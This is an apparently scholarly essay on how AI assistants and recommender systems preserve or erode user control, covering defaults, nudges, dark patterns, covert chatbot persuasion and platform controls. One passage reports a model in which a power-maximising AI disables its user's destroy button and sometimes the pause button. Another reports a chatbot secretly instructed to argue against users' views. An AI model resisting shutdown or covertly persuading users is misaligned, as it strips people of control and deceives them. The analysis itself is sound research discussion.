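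Faas and colleagues compared the groups with a rank-based test, which produces a statistic called *H*. Dividing *H* by 273, one less than the number of participants, gives the share of the variation in ranks explained by the number of available actions.

| Measure | *H* | Share of variation | People with one available action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 128.88 | 47% | More accurate than every other group |
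| Perceived autonomy | 38.35 | 14% | Lower than every other group |
| Task load | 30.71 | 11% | Lower than with four or six actions |
| Decision time | 28.79 | 11% | Faster than every other group |
| Meaningfulness of the task | 15.52 | 6% | Lower than with two or six actions |

The number of actions had no significant effect on motivation. The effect on accuracy was the largest but also the least surprising, because a participant whose only available action was the right one could fail only by not choosing it in time.

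The effect on autonomy was moderate. On a seven-point scale, people with six actions rated their autonomy 0.45 points higher than people with one after the first video, 0.95 points higher after the fifth and 0.88 points higher after the ninth. In the tenth video the drone crashed whatever people did, though those with six actions could try alternatives. The one-action group's rating then fell to 0.46 points below where it had started, while the six-action group's was almost the same as at the start.

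People who could choose between two actions did not feel significantly less autonomous than people who could choose between six. This helps anyone who wants to remove bad options without making people feel powerless. But Faas and colleagues worry that designers could exploit it by offering pseudo-choices, which keep people feeling autonomous without giving them real influence. So feeling autonomous is weak evidence that someone has control.

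Among people with at least two actions to choose from, accuracy was about 5 percentage points higher for each extra point of perceived autonomy. Feeling autonomous may have helped them decide well, or success may have made them feel more autonomous, since they learned after every video whether they had saved the drone.

Neither experiment shows what happens when the AI removes the right answer. If the only available action is right with probability *q*, even a perfect overseer can't save more than that share of the drones. Someone who would save 70% of the drones without help does better with an AI that is right 90% of the time and worse with one that is right 60% of the time. Faas and colleagues set *q* to one for the nine scored videos and point out that near-perfect AI recommendations are unusual in practice.

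Ten videos may also be too few to show how people react to having little say in their work. Faas and colleagues describe a case study by Strich, Mayer and Fiedler, *What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?* (2021), of loan officers whose main job was to enter data into an AI system and tell applicants its decisions. The officers began to manipulate the data to influence those decisions. A bank in that position could end up with worse decisions than if it had let its officers overrule the system openly.

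### Without agreement, knowledge or a way back

Ulysses agreed to be tied to the mast, knew he was tied, and could expect to be freed once the ship had passed the Sirens. Many people who use AI assistants lack at least one of these protections.

Suppose the crew had tied him up without asking. He would still have survived, so on this view they would not have harmed him. Defenders of the view can still say that the crew wronged him, much as a stranger who lets himself into an empty house and leaves everything as it was wrongs the owner without harming her. But their objection to the crew is weaker than most people would like. According to the introduction to Dworkin's *Paternalism*, Dworkin finds two arguments in John Stuart Mill against interfering with people for their own good, one based on good consequences and the other on the absolute value of free choice. Dworkin thinks that the first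 can establish only a presumption against interfering, and someone who denies that choice matters in itself cannot use the second.

The strength of the presumption depends on how much the assistant knows. In the firefighting game it was weak, because everyone wanted the same thing and the AI was better at getting it. It is much stronger when a company serves millions of travellers and guesses what each one wants from a few past bookings, and stronger still if the company earns a commission on the flights it leaves available. A person's agreement is good evidence that an arrangement suits her, so without it someone has to show by other means that she is better off.

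A person who doesn't know about an arrangement can't correct it when it goes wrong. Buijsman and colleagues point out that most tools give some sign when they fail. A radiologist can see that a patient has stopped holding their breath and pause the scan. AI systems often give no such sign, so people struggle to tell when to rely on them and when to step in. If an assistant also hides the options it has removed, the user has no reason to look for a mistake. Participants in both experiments could see the actions they were not allowed to take, greyed out or faded, so the results provide little evidence about assistants that remove options secretly.

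An arrangement that someone can't reverse is risky even if she agreed to it, because her wants may change, the assistant may get worse, or she may lose the skill to do the task herself. Heitzig and Potham show that a system designed to increase a person's power would sometimes ask her to confirm a command before acting on it. In their example, the system asks for confirmation once when the user makes mistakes 10% of the time and each step of delay loses 1% of the value of her goal. They also suggest making the system plan for the possibility that it will stop working, so that people don't come to depend on it too much.

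But the same kind of system might prevent its user from getting rid of it. In another of their models, the user can have a pause button and a destroy button, and the system decides whether each one works. For most settings it disables the destroy button, because using it would end the system's help for good. It usually leaves the pause button working, unless she is too likely to use it or would lose too much help while the system was paused. The system does all this because it is trying to maximise her power. The same danger arises if we judge harm only by outcomes, because whoever estimates the outcomes can also decide that she is better off not being allowed to leave.

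The view can survive these cases if its defenders accept that an assistant harms a person under any of these conditions:

- She ends up worse off than in the reference condition, judged by what she wants rather than by what the assistant was set to maximise.
- Her prospects get worse, because she may come to want something that she can no longer get or may be unable to correct the assistant's mistakes.
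- She minds having less say, or her work comes to feel pointless, since how her life feels to her is part of how well it goes.

On this view, a person's agreement, knowledge and ability to reverse the change matter because they make such harms less likely. If one of them is missing, whoever set up the assistant has to show that the person is no worse off.

The view is hardest to accept when nothing ever goes wrong. Suppose an assistant books everyone on the 9:10, whatever they ask for. One traveller asks for the 9:10 every week for ten years and never learns that the assistant would have ignored any other request. She gets every flight she wants, so on this view she is just as well off as a traveller whose assistant would have booked any of the eight flights.

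## Whether an open option protects people who rarely use it

Suppose an assistant would book any of the eight flights, but it always proposes the 9:10 and the traveller always accepts. Her bookings look the same as those of someone whose assistant ignores requests for any other flight. If losing options is the only harm, she has not been harmed, because she could ask for another flight at any time. If control also matters, we need to know whether she would ask for another flight when she wanted one. That is partly an empirical question, and researchers have studied it mostly in pensions, organ donation and shopping, though some recent experiments involve AI.

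### How presentation steers people

A default is what a person gets by doing nothing. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, describe three reasons people keep a default. They may read it as advice from whoever designed the choice (endorsement), they may want to avoid the effort of changing it (ease), or they may feel that they already have it and would be giving something up (endowment). Treating a default as advice can be sensible. A traveller who trusts her assistant learns something from the flight it proposes, as she would from a friend's recommendation, but the proposal may mislead her if an airline is paying for it.

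The order of a list matters because many people stop reading early. Suppose a traveller would accept any of three flights and takes the first acceptable one she sees. She gets a flight that suits her, but whoever orders the list decides which of the three she gets.

Even a small effort can put people off when much more is at stake. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) cites a study of new employees in which 86% joined a retirement plan when it was the default, but only 50% joined when they had to choose it. Most of those who stayed out probably never compared the effort of filling out a form with the value of a pension, since it seems unlikely that so many would have decided the pension wasn't worth the effort.

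An assistant that asks "Shall I book the 9:10?" influences the traveller in three ways. It brings one flight to mind before the rest, makes agreeing easier than asking for alternatives, and sounds like advice. She can still get a different flight by asking for it, but because of these influences she may not ask for the one she wants.

### How much defaults change

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 comparisons of opt-out and opt-in versions of the same choice, covering 73,675 people. When the choice was yes or no, making an option the default raised its uptake by 27 percentage points on average. Across all 58 comparisons, the effect was 0.68 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of a measure from person to person).

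The results varied a great deal. Of the 58 comparisons, 46 showed a significant effect in the expected direction, ten showed no significant effect, and in two the default made people less likely to choose that option. Effects were larger for consumer purchases than for other decisions, and larger when the default looked like a recommendation or the status quo.

The ease of switching made no measurable difference, but few of the studies varied it much. Real institutions sometimes vary it a lot. Chile at first let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, then required a notarised statement instead. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* estimates that making an option inconvenient has an effect of 0.67 standard deviations, but the estimate comes from only five results and its margin of error runs from 0.14 to 1.19.

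### The dispute over nudges in general

Defaults are one kind of nudge, and researchers disagree about how well nudges work as a group. In 2022, Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. But studies that find no effect are less likely to be published, so an average of published results can be too high.

Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the data with a method that estimates how many results are missing, and the average fell to 0.04. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three other corrections and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08.

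The title of the first reply is too broad to cover defaults. Maier and colleagues found strong evidence that nudges based on information, such as labels, have no effect on average. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, including defaults, they estimated an effect of 0.12, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43. They called that evidence undecided. Szaszi and colleagues are pessimistic about nudges but name defaults as an exception.

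The effects also vary widely around the corrected averages. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that in the models behind both replies, many nudges have sizeable effects in the intended direction and about as many have sizeable effects in the opposite direction, so they cancel out. Since 91% of the published effects are positive, the models can be right only if researchers left most of the negative ones unpublished. An equally good explanation is that most nudges do very little and a few do a lot. The article averages only the positive effects in each model and gets 0.26 and 0.44. But these averages would be positive even if nudges backfired as often as they worked, so they are weak support for nudging as a policy.

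The direction of an effect matters less for a person's control. The wording of a reminder that backfires has still changed what people do, so an average effect near zero doesn't show that presentation has little influence. The research blog Data Colada doubts that such an average means anything. In one example it gives, Mertens and colleagues included a study's significant result for white students but left out the non-significant result for the whole sample.

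In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) avoided the problem of missing studies by obtaining the results of every trial run by two large American nudge units, which apply behavioural science to government services. In 126 trials with 23 million people, the average nudge raised uptake by 1.4 percentage points, from a base of about 17%. In 26 comparable trials from academic journals, the average was 8.7 points. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that academic trials without a significant result had about a one in ten chance of being published. When they corrected for this, the academic average fell to 3.2 points.

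The government figure is almost no guide to the effect of defaults. Most of these nudges were letters and emails with simpler wording, reminders or comparisons with other people. Only one trial changed a default, and DellaVigna and Linos excluded it from their main analysis. A better letter may therefore change what one or two people in a hundred do, compared with 27 for a default. The default figure is more relevant to an assistant that goes ahead unless its user objects. It could still be too high, since Jachimowicz and colleagues used an older check for missing studies. That check suggested that large effects were missing rather than small ones, but they warn that it is less reliable when results vary so much.

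### Shifts towards what people want

A shift of 27 points can mean that more people are getting what they want, even though it may look like a large loss of control. Suppose an airline starts ticking the travel insurance box in advance, and sales rise from 30 to 57 in every 100 bookings on each of two routes. On the first route, 60 of every 100 travellers want insurance, but half of them used to forget to tick the box. The new default covers 27 of those who forgot, so the number of people who get what they want rises from 70 to 97. On the second route, only 30 want insurance, and they always remembered to tick the box. There the default sells insurance to 27 people who don't want it, so the number who get what they want falls from 100 to 73.

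We can't tell these cases apart from the pooled studies of defaults, because Jachimowicz and colleagues compared only opting in with opting out. *The Limits of Defaults* describes an organ donation experiment that also included a group who had to choose one way or the other. When donation was the default, 82% of participants chose to donate, compared with 79% when they had to choose and 42% when the default was not to donate. If the active choices show what people wanted, the donation rate was 3 points away from it under the first default and 37 points away under the second. Making donation the default would therefore have moved most of the people affected by the change towards their own preference.

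Even so, people can get what they want without controlling whether they get it. A government that registered everyone as a donor and ignored all objections would satisfy the same 79%. In the experiment, the outcome for at least 40 in every 100 people depended on which default the researchers chose. Those who wanted to donate did well under one default because its designer had guessed correctly, but they would have done badly under the other. Similarly, Enoch's diner kept to his commitments because of where someone had put the bacon.

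Totals can also hide errors that cancel out. If 79% of people want to donate and 82% are registered as donors, as few as 3 people in 100 may have the wrong result. But if all 21 who object are registered and 18 who want to donate are not, 39 have the wrong result.

A better study would ask people what they want some time beforehand, then randomly assign them to one default, the opposite default or an active choice. If nearly everyone who wants insurance gets it under both defaults, and nearly everyone else goes without, the default has taken away little control. If people end up with the default whether or not they wanted insurance, the default has settled the outcome. The researchers could then tell people what they had got and let them change it for free, to identify those who hadn't noticed. This wouldn't work for someone like Sunstein's Mary, whose preference comes from the default itself.

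*Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review of research on self-regulation, cites a finding that people's susceptibility to nudges depended on whether they already wanted the option the nudge favored, not on whether anyone told them about the nudge. If this holds widely, many nudges do more to help people act on their goals than to override those goals, and telling people about a nudge may do little to protect those it doesn't suit.

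Allcott, Cohen and colleagues (2025) also show, in *When Do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?*, that the benefit of a nudge depends partly on how it changes the variance of people's mistakes, not just on its average effect. For example, a warning label might reduce total sales of sugary drinks by the right amount, but only because it deters people who rarely buy them, while those who drink the most buy as many as before.

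### Interfaces built to mislead

A loss of control is easier to show when a company designs an interface to get a particular answer. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) studied interfaces whose designers knowingly confuse users, manipulate them or make it hard for them to express their actual preferences. They offered identity-theft protection to large samples of American adults that matched the online population. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, participants believed they would be spending their own money, but the researchers never charged them and told them the truth afterwards.

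According to the University of Chicago Law School, people who saw a mild version of these designs were more than twice as likely to sign up as people who saw a plain offer, and people who saw an aggressive version were nearly four times as likely, though everyone could refuse. Assuming the designs put off nobody who would have accepted the plain offer, more than half of those who signed up under the mild version would have refused the plain offer, as would nearly three quarters of those who signed up under the aggressive version.

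Like the active choice in the organ donation experiment, the plain offer indicates what people want, though imperfectly, since some may have refused the service without much thought. But the designs gave people no better reason to want the service, so it is hard to argue that the designs helped anyone act on a goal.

The mild version also made people less angry than the aggressive one. This weakens a common defence of open options, that people will complain or leave if a company treats them badly. A company that steers users gently may sell less than an aggressive one, but it also gives them less reason to look for a way to leave.

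### When an AI seems to know the answer

In the experiments so far, someone arranged the options to favour one of them. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested whether people chose differently merely because they believed an AI had predicted their choice.

The experiment used a version of Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory. Box A contains $1, and Box B contains either $3 or nothing. A participant can take both boxes or only Box B. She learns that an AI has already predicted her choice. Box B contains $3 if the AI predicted that she would take only Box B, and it is empty if the AI predicted that she would take both. Her choice can't change the contents, so taking both boxes always pays $1 more than taking only Box B. For comparison, other participants learned that a random device had determined the contents of Box B.

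Another study used the same structure in everyday scenarios about a job interview, a mobile data coupon and work on a freelancing platform. The table shows how often people gave up the guaranteed reward.

| Setting | Random device or no prediction | AI prediction | Human expert's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes, first study | 26% | 41% | Not tested |
| Boxes, second study, no contact with the AI | 15% | 45% | Not tested |
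| Boxes, second study, after a short chat with the AI | 15% | 42% | Not tested |
| Everyday scenarios | 11% | 27% | 37% |

Across the two studies with boxes, about 43% of people in the AI groups left the dollar behind. Each of them lost $1 out of a possible $4 if Box B was full, and all they could have earned if it was empty. The AI groups as a whole therefore earned between 10.7% and 42.9% less than if everyone in them had taken both boxes.

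Naito and Shirado don't regard leaving the dollar in Box A as simply irrational. Some philosophers argue that a person should treat her own choice as evidence of what a good predictor has foreseen, so taking only Box B suggests that it is full. If the predictor is right with probability *p*, a person who reasons this way expects 3*p* dollars from Box B alone and 1 + 3(1 − *p*) from both boxes. Box B alone is the better choice only when *p* is above two thirds. Participants in the AI groups put the accuracy at about 62% on average, and those who left the dollar did not give significantly higher estimates than those who took it. So even by this reasoning, the typical participant should have taken both boxes.

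Experience helped only partly. In another study, people played five rounds and saw the result after each one. For half of them, the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, so Box B was always empty. In the final round, 31% still took only Box B, about twice the share who did so with a random device in the earlier study.

Many people didn't take the dollar in Box A, although it was in plain sight and free to take, and nobody advised against taking it. An open option can hardly be easier to use. However, the effect isn't peculiar to AI, and it was somewhat larger with human experts. The tasks also differed from ordinary assistance because the reward depended on the prediction. When a travel assistant predicts that its user will want the 9:10 flight, the prediction doesn't change what the other flights are worth to her, so the effect on her choice might be much smaller.

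### Covert and open persuasion

An assistant could also try to change what its users think. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot and paid 3,160 registered voters from three American states to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they secretly instructed one group's chatbot to argue against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. They told it to do so only when a conversation offered a natural opening, such as a question about jobs or savings. A second group used an unmodified chatbot throughout. A third group also used an unmodified chatbot, but then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

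Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a question about a payment of $1,500 a month, these shifts correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero effect.

Timing explains part of the difference, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately. Among users who had given the covert chatbot a chance to bring up basic income in the day before the final survey, its effect was 0.099, still less than a third of the open conversation's. The main reason seems to be that the covert chatbot had few chances and said little when it got one. Although Velez and colleagues added features to encourage talk about economics, 40% of users in the covert group never saw basic income mentioned. When it did come up, the chatbot typically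 used 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

Users in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it after the study. They used it as much as the others during the eight weeks, but this is weak evidence about whether they would have left, because the researchers were paying them for at least ten conversations a week.

Covert steering by a travel or shopping assistant may not be as harmless. People rarely discuss basic income with a chatbot, but every conversation with a travel assistant is about something that a sponsor may want to sell. An earlier test in the same project was closer to that situation. Velez and colleagues paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot, which presented some with a favourable view of social media and others with a balanced one. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard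 deviations, about five times as much as the covert campaign, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

The 21-point shift is a separate issue, because open persuasion need not reduce anyone's control. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. If a traveller changes her mind because the assistant points out that the 9:10 is often late, her action still depends on what she wants, and she now knows more about how to get it.

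This defence assumes that people do inspect the reasons, which may be hard in a conversation with an AI. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers, mostly because they could produce more information faster. Human experts who had practised against the AI could match it once the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. A listener who can't check claims as fast as they arrive may accept more of them than she would with time to think.

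People also resist an AI less than they resist a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person and others believed they were talking to a chatbot. Although both groups were equally free to object, those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people in pilot studies saw an AI's position as fixed, which made arguing with it seem pointless.

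### Whom an open option protects

An open option protects a person best when she knows what she wants, can see that the assistant is offering something else, and has enough at stake to object. A traveller who has to reach a funeral will refuse the 10:40 flight if it would make her late, however the assistant presents it. Someone who doesn't mind which flight she takes may accept every proposal, but she loses little.

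Open options do much less for people who have a real interest at stake but never an urgent reason to act. The employees who missed out on a pension could have joined on any working day, but waiting one more day never made much difference. People may well hand this kind of decision to an assistant, because it matters to them but they don't enjoy making it. For them, a well-chosen default is likely to be worth more than an opt-out they will never use, though it leaves them dependent on whoever chooses the default.

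This makes it harder to apply Boudreaux's proposal to monitor how often people override AI recommendations. Overrides will be rare if an assistant suits its users, but also if they have stopped checking its recommendations. A company could distinguish these cases by occasionally proposing a flight that clashes with the user's calendar and counting how many people object, as long as it corrected the proposal before charging anyone.

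People who never use an option may still benefit from those who do. If a few careful travellers notice that the assistant favours a sponsor and leave, the company has a reason to stop, which also helps everyone else. But this works only if the company treats all its users alike. An assistant that learns which users compare prices could give them unbiased answers and steer only the others toward the sponsor. The careful users would then no longer protect the rest.

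## What recommender systems remove and what they blunt

Keeping an option available doesn't protect people if using it changes nothing. Recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos, films, products or posts a person sees next, are a good place to look for this problem because outsiders can press the buttons platforms provide and record what happens.

*Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability* (Curmei, Dean and Recht, 2021) describes a common two-part design. A scoring function predicts how much a user will like each item in the catalogue, based on past ratings, clicks or viewing time. A selection rule then shows the items with the highest scores or draws items at random, with better odds for higher scores.

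Removal can happen at selection, if nothing the user does would raise an item's score enough for it to appear. Coarsening can happen at scoring. A person may watch a video to the end because she likes it, because it upsets her or because she fell asleep, and a system that learns from viewing time treats all three alike. Coarsening can also happen after she has said clearly what she wants, if the system gives her request little weight.

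### Films that no rating can bring up

In *Recommendations and User Agency*, Dean, Rich and Recht (2019) devised a test for removal. An item is reachable if there are any ratings a user could give that would bring it into her recommendations. Because the test concerns only what she could do, it requires no theory of her likely behavior.

They applied it to matrix factorisation, a widely used method that describes each film and each user by a list of *d* numbers. The predicted rating is

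*q*₁*p*₁ + *q*₂*p*₂ + … + *q*ᵈ*p*ᵈ

where the *q*s describe the film and the *p*s describe the user. (The full model also adjusts for films that everyone likes and users who rate everything highly.) When a user changes her ratings, the *p*s change and the *q*s stay the same.

Suppose *d* is 2, and the catalogue has a comedy at (4, 0), a thriller at (0, 4) and a comedy thriller at (2, 2). For a user at (1, 0.5), the predicted ratings are 4, 2 and 3. The comedy thriller's score is the average of the other two for every user, so if the system shows only the top film, no set of ratings will put the comedy thriller clearly ahead. Dean and colleagues prove that, in general, a film can come top for somebody only if its point is not a weighted average of other films' points.

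Real systems show several items at once, which makes it very slow to check exactly which films are reachable. Dean and colleagues instead checked whether each film would make the list of an imagined user whose numbers were the same as the film's. If it would, the film is reachable. A film that fails this test might still be shown to a user with different numbers, so the test gives only a minimum for the share of reachable films.

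They trained models of different sizes on about 10 million ratings of 10,681 films from the website MovieLens. When a model used 16 numbers to represent each film, about 60% of the films passed for users who had seen fewer than 100 films. Up to about 40% of the films, or roughly 4,000, may therefore have been out of everyone's reach. With 256 or 512 numbers, about 99% passed. The films that failed tended to have fewer and lower ratings. The problem could grow over time, because a film the system never recommends will collect few new ratings.

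A film that the system can recommend to somebody may still be out of reach for a particular user. In a study of 100 users and the 1,000 most-rated films, Dean and colleagues found that users with longer rating histories could reach more films by editing their ratings, up to a limit. The limit was higher for larger models, but users needed more ratings to get there. When users could rate only five new films, they could reach slightly more films if those five were chosen at random than if they were the five with the highest predicted ratings. So a system that shows people only what it expects them to like gives them slightly less control over what it recommends next.

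The test is lenient on recommenders because it counts a film as reachable even if the user could get it recommended only by giving low ratings to films she loves. Dean and colleagues warn that passing the test may give "an appearance of fairness without substance" if people would never do what it assumes.

### Adding randomness

Many recommenders include some randomness, so every item has a chance of being shown. For these systems, Curmei and colleagues calculate how high a user could raise her probability of seeing a given item by changing her ratings.

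In one simple design, the system shows the top-scoring item with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks at random from the rest. Suppose there are 101 films and ε is 10%. A user can get a 90% chance of seeing any film she can bring to the top. Her chance of seeing a film she can't bring to the top is at most 0.1%, which is 10% shared among 100 films. Raising ε to 50% raises that limit to 0.5%, but it lowers her best chance of seeing a film she can bring to the top to 50%. The randomness makes removal slightly less severe but coarsens her control over the films she can reach. Curmei and colleagues similarly say that users can't control the exploration that randomness adds.

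They found a similar trade-off using a million MovieLens ratings and a selection rule that can favour higher scores more or less strictly. With a looser rule, users could give more films a better-than-random chance of being recommended to them. With a stricter rule, they could raise more films above a 5% chance, and their own ratings had more effect on what they saw.

Curmei and colleagues also prove that a system can predict ratings accurately without making items unreachable. Their method gives each film one more number, chosen so that all the films' points are the same distance from zero. The comedy becomes (4, 0, 0), the thriller (0, 4, 0) and the comedy thriller about (2, 2, 2.8). No point is now a weighted average of the others. Each user's extra number starts at zero, so the predictions stay the same. But if a user's later ratings move her to (1, 1, 1), the comedy thriller scores 6.8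 and the others 4 each. The proof assumes that she can rate enough varied films on a scale with no upper or lower limit, so she might not get that far on a five-star scale.

### When search can find what the feed never shows

Most platforms with a feed also have a search box. A user who knows the title of the comedy thriller can search for it and watch it, so the recommender has not removed it for her. If she has never heard of the film, she needs a practical way to discover it, as she would with a flight that the assistant never lists. Searching for "funny thrillers" might work, but if that search also ranks and cuts its results by predicted preference, the film may in effect have been removed.

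She might also find the film by following recommendations from one item to the next. *Improving Reachability and Navigability in Recommender Systems* (2015) simulated people doing this on two datasets and found that, under plausible limits, none of the recommendation networks was navigable. Adding more varied recommendations helped.

The loss is greater for the film's makers. Dean and colleagues cite a report that more than 70% of YouTube views came from recommended videos. Search helps only viewers who already have some idea what they want, so a film that is never recommended could lose most of its potential audience even though anyone can watch it.

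### Whether "not interested" works

*Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), a study of YouTube for the non-profit Mozilla, is the best-known test of user controls. Volunteers installed a browser extension that put a "Stop Recommending" button on every video. According to *Meager and inadequate*, Mozilla's account of the experiment, the extension randomly assigned people to five groups. In four groups, pressing the button secretly activated one of YouTube's own controls, and in the fifth it did nothing. Research assistants then judged whether later recommendations were too similar to videos the volunteers had rejected.

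Mozilla reports that "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, removing the video from the watch history prevented 29%, "Dislike" prevented 12%, and "Not interested" prevented 11%. In the group whose button did nothing, only about 2.3% of recommendations were unwanted.

According to Mezha, YouTube replied that its controls are not meant to filter out whole topics or viewpoints. If so, the study partly measured something the buttons were never supposed to do. But a user who presses "Not interested" on a horror clip may well think she is rejecting horror, and the label misleads her if the button applies only to that clip. "Don't recommend channel" is clearer, but it didn't fully work. Videos from the rejected channel fell from about 0.4% of later recommendations to about 0.1%, when one would expect none.

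*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) reports a very different result from automated accounts. Each account watched 40 videos on a topic, such as right-wing politics, then repeatedly tried one way of getting rid of it. The "Not interested" button worked best, removing 88% of the topic's recommendations from the homepage. None of the methods significantly changed the recommendations beside a playing video.

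The two studies can both be right, because the button can work well for a very persistent user and still do little for an ordinary one. The automated accounts rejected one topic repeatedly and didn't go back to watching it, whereas the volunteers rejected whatever they chose and kept using YouTube. Mozilla also counted recommendations beside videos, where both studies found that the controls had less effect.

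Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, ran a more controlled test on TikTok. They copied one account's viewing history to several others, so that the accounts started with the same history and differed only in what they did next. In a test with cooking videos, the videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that marked them "Not interested". The last figure is close to what a new account sees.

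| What the user does | Where, and who did it | Reduction in unwanted items |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | YouTube, volunteers | 43% |
| Removes the video from watch history | YouTube, volunteers | 29% |
| "Dislike" | YouTube, volunteers | 12% |
| "Not interested" | YouTube, volunteers | 11% |
| "Not interested" | YouTube homepage, automated accounts | 88% |
| "Not interested" | TikTok, automated accounts | 84% |
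| Skips the video | TikTok, automated accounts | 48% |

Kaplan and colleagues then ran 15 longer tests on cooking, fitness and sports betting. "Not interested" worked better than skipping in ten of them, with no significant difference in the other five. Next, some accounts started watching the topic again while others kept rejecting it. The topic came back in 5 of the 15 tests for accounts that had used "Not interested", and in 11 for those that had only skipped.

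Perhaps a topic shouldn't always stay away in these cases. Someone who has started to enjoy cooking again would want cooking videos back in her feed. But someone trying to give up gambling may watch a betting video in a weak moment, and she would want her earlier request to count for more than that view. TikTok can't tell these people apart by what they watch. It could ask them, or honor an explicit request until the user withdraws it.

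Many people never use these controls. In a survey of 300 American YouTube users, Liu and colleagues found that 44% didn't know about "Not interested". TikTok puts its version behind a long press or inside the "Share" menu. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) examined data from the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, where users watched an average of 7,417 videos each during the study, but only about 29% gave negative feedback on any of them. Some of the rest may have been satisfied, but data from Mozilla's extension suggest that effort also matters. Among volunteers who gave feedback no more than 50 times, those with the one-click button gave it 50 times per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 23 for those who had only YouTube's own menus.

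The figures in the table may become outdated. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier tests after three years and found that the platform's behaviour had changed significantly.

### Telling the feed what to show

Platforms have started to let people describe what they want instead of only rejecting what they get. There is less evidence about these tools, and much of it comes from the companies that build them.

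Topic settings are the simplest kind. A reporter for Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* added "snowboarding" to a list of interests, and the next video on Reels, Instagram's short-video feed, carried that tag but showed skiing. *CLEAR* (2026) describes a system tested on Reels that responded to 79.6% of newly declared interests, so about one in five had no effect. Independent judges found 87.2% of the resulting recommendations on topic. These figures cover requests to see more of a topic, and getting rid of one may be harder.

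Requests in ordinary language allow more detail. *CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to judge which items would suit a request such as "I want to see respectful posts with a different perspective than mine", then trained smaller models to imitate those judgements quickly enough for a live recommender. In a study of 19 users of the film site Letterboxd, participants felt more in control and were more satisfied. That is encouraging, but the drone experiment showed that people can feel almost as autonomous with two options as with six.

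Larger trials measured behaviour. *Interactive Recommendation Agent with Active User Commands* (2025) compared typed requests with preset complaint options for three months on an Asian shopping platform. Typed requests gave better results, but by only 3.3% even in the group that benefited most. *Shape Your Feed* (2026) tested a conversational system on adults in the United States and Canada for several months, and users gave negative feedback about their recommendations less often. Some of that drop could have come from people typing a complaint instead of pressing "dislike".

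The same trial included a group that got the new feedback buttons without the system behind them. People in this group clicked 3.3% more, but their feeds did not improve significantly. A company that judged its controls by how often people used them would have counted the buttons as a success.

A request can also fail because of how the user words it. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, note that people often don't foresee the gaps and borderline cases in their descriptions. Someone who asks for "no politics" may not have decided whether that includes a local election or a friend's post about a protest. Popowski and colleagues built an interview to ask users about such cases first. Participants significantly preferred the resulting feeds to those made from descriptions they had written unaided. The interview helps people ask for what they want, which a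 better recommender alone could not do.

How long a request lasts also matters. In February 2026, Meta introduced a feature on its social network Threads that lets users write a public post beginning "Dear Algo" and say what they want to see more or less of, which changes their feed for three days (Meta, 2026). *Dear Algo* (2026), a technical paper on the feature, found that 84 of 89 posts that passed its filter matched the request exactly and the other five matched it partly, so the system can be very precise in what it lets through. Three days is long enough to follow a football tournament, but someone who never wants to see betting videos would have to repeat the request every three days.

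### A choice that Meta kept undoing

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives people a cruder but more general control. It requires the largest platforms to offer a version of their recommender that doesn't use profiling, which means predicting a person's interests from data about her. Facebook and Instagram offered such a feed, but the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom argued that people could not set it permanently.

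EDRi's *Judge in the Bits of Freedom vs. Meta lawsuit* reports that Meta had hidden the non-profiled feed behind a logo. People who chose it lost direct access to features such as private messages, and the app went back to the profiled feed every time they opened it.

These are different kinds of loss. Hiding the feed weakens the link between wanting it and asking for it. Making people give up easy access to their messages to use it partly removes the option. The reset weakens the link between the choice and the outcome, because the choice lasted only until the next visit. A person who opened Instagram ten times a day would have had to make the same choice 3,650 times a year. Having to fill in even one form keeps many employees out of a pension, so few people were likely to keep choosing the feed that often.

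On 2 October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ruled against Meta in preliminary proceedings. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the court ordered Meta to make the option directly and easily accessible for each type of content, and to keep the user's choice in place when she moved around the app or reopened it. According to Civitates' *Bits of Freedom*, the judge called Meta's design "a significant disruption of the autonomy of Facebook and Instagram users".

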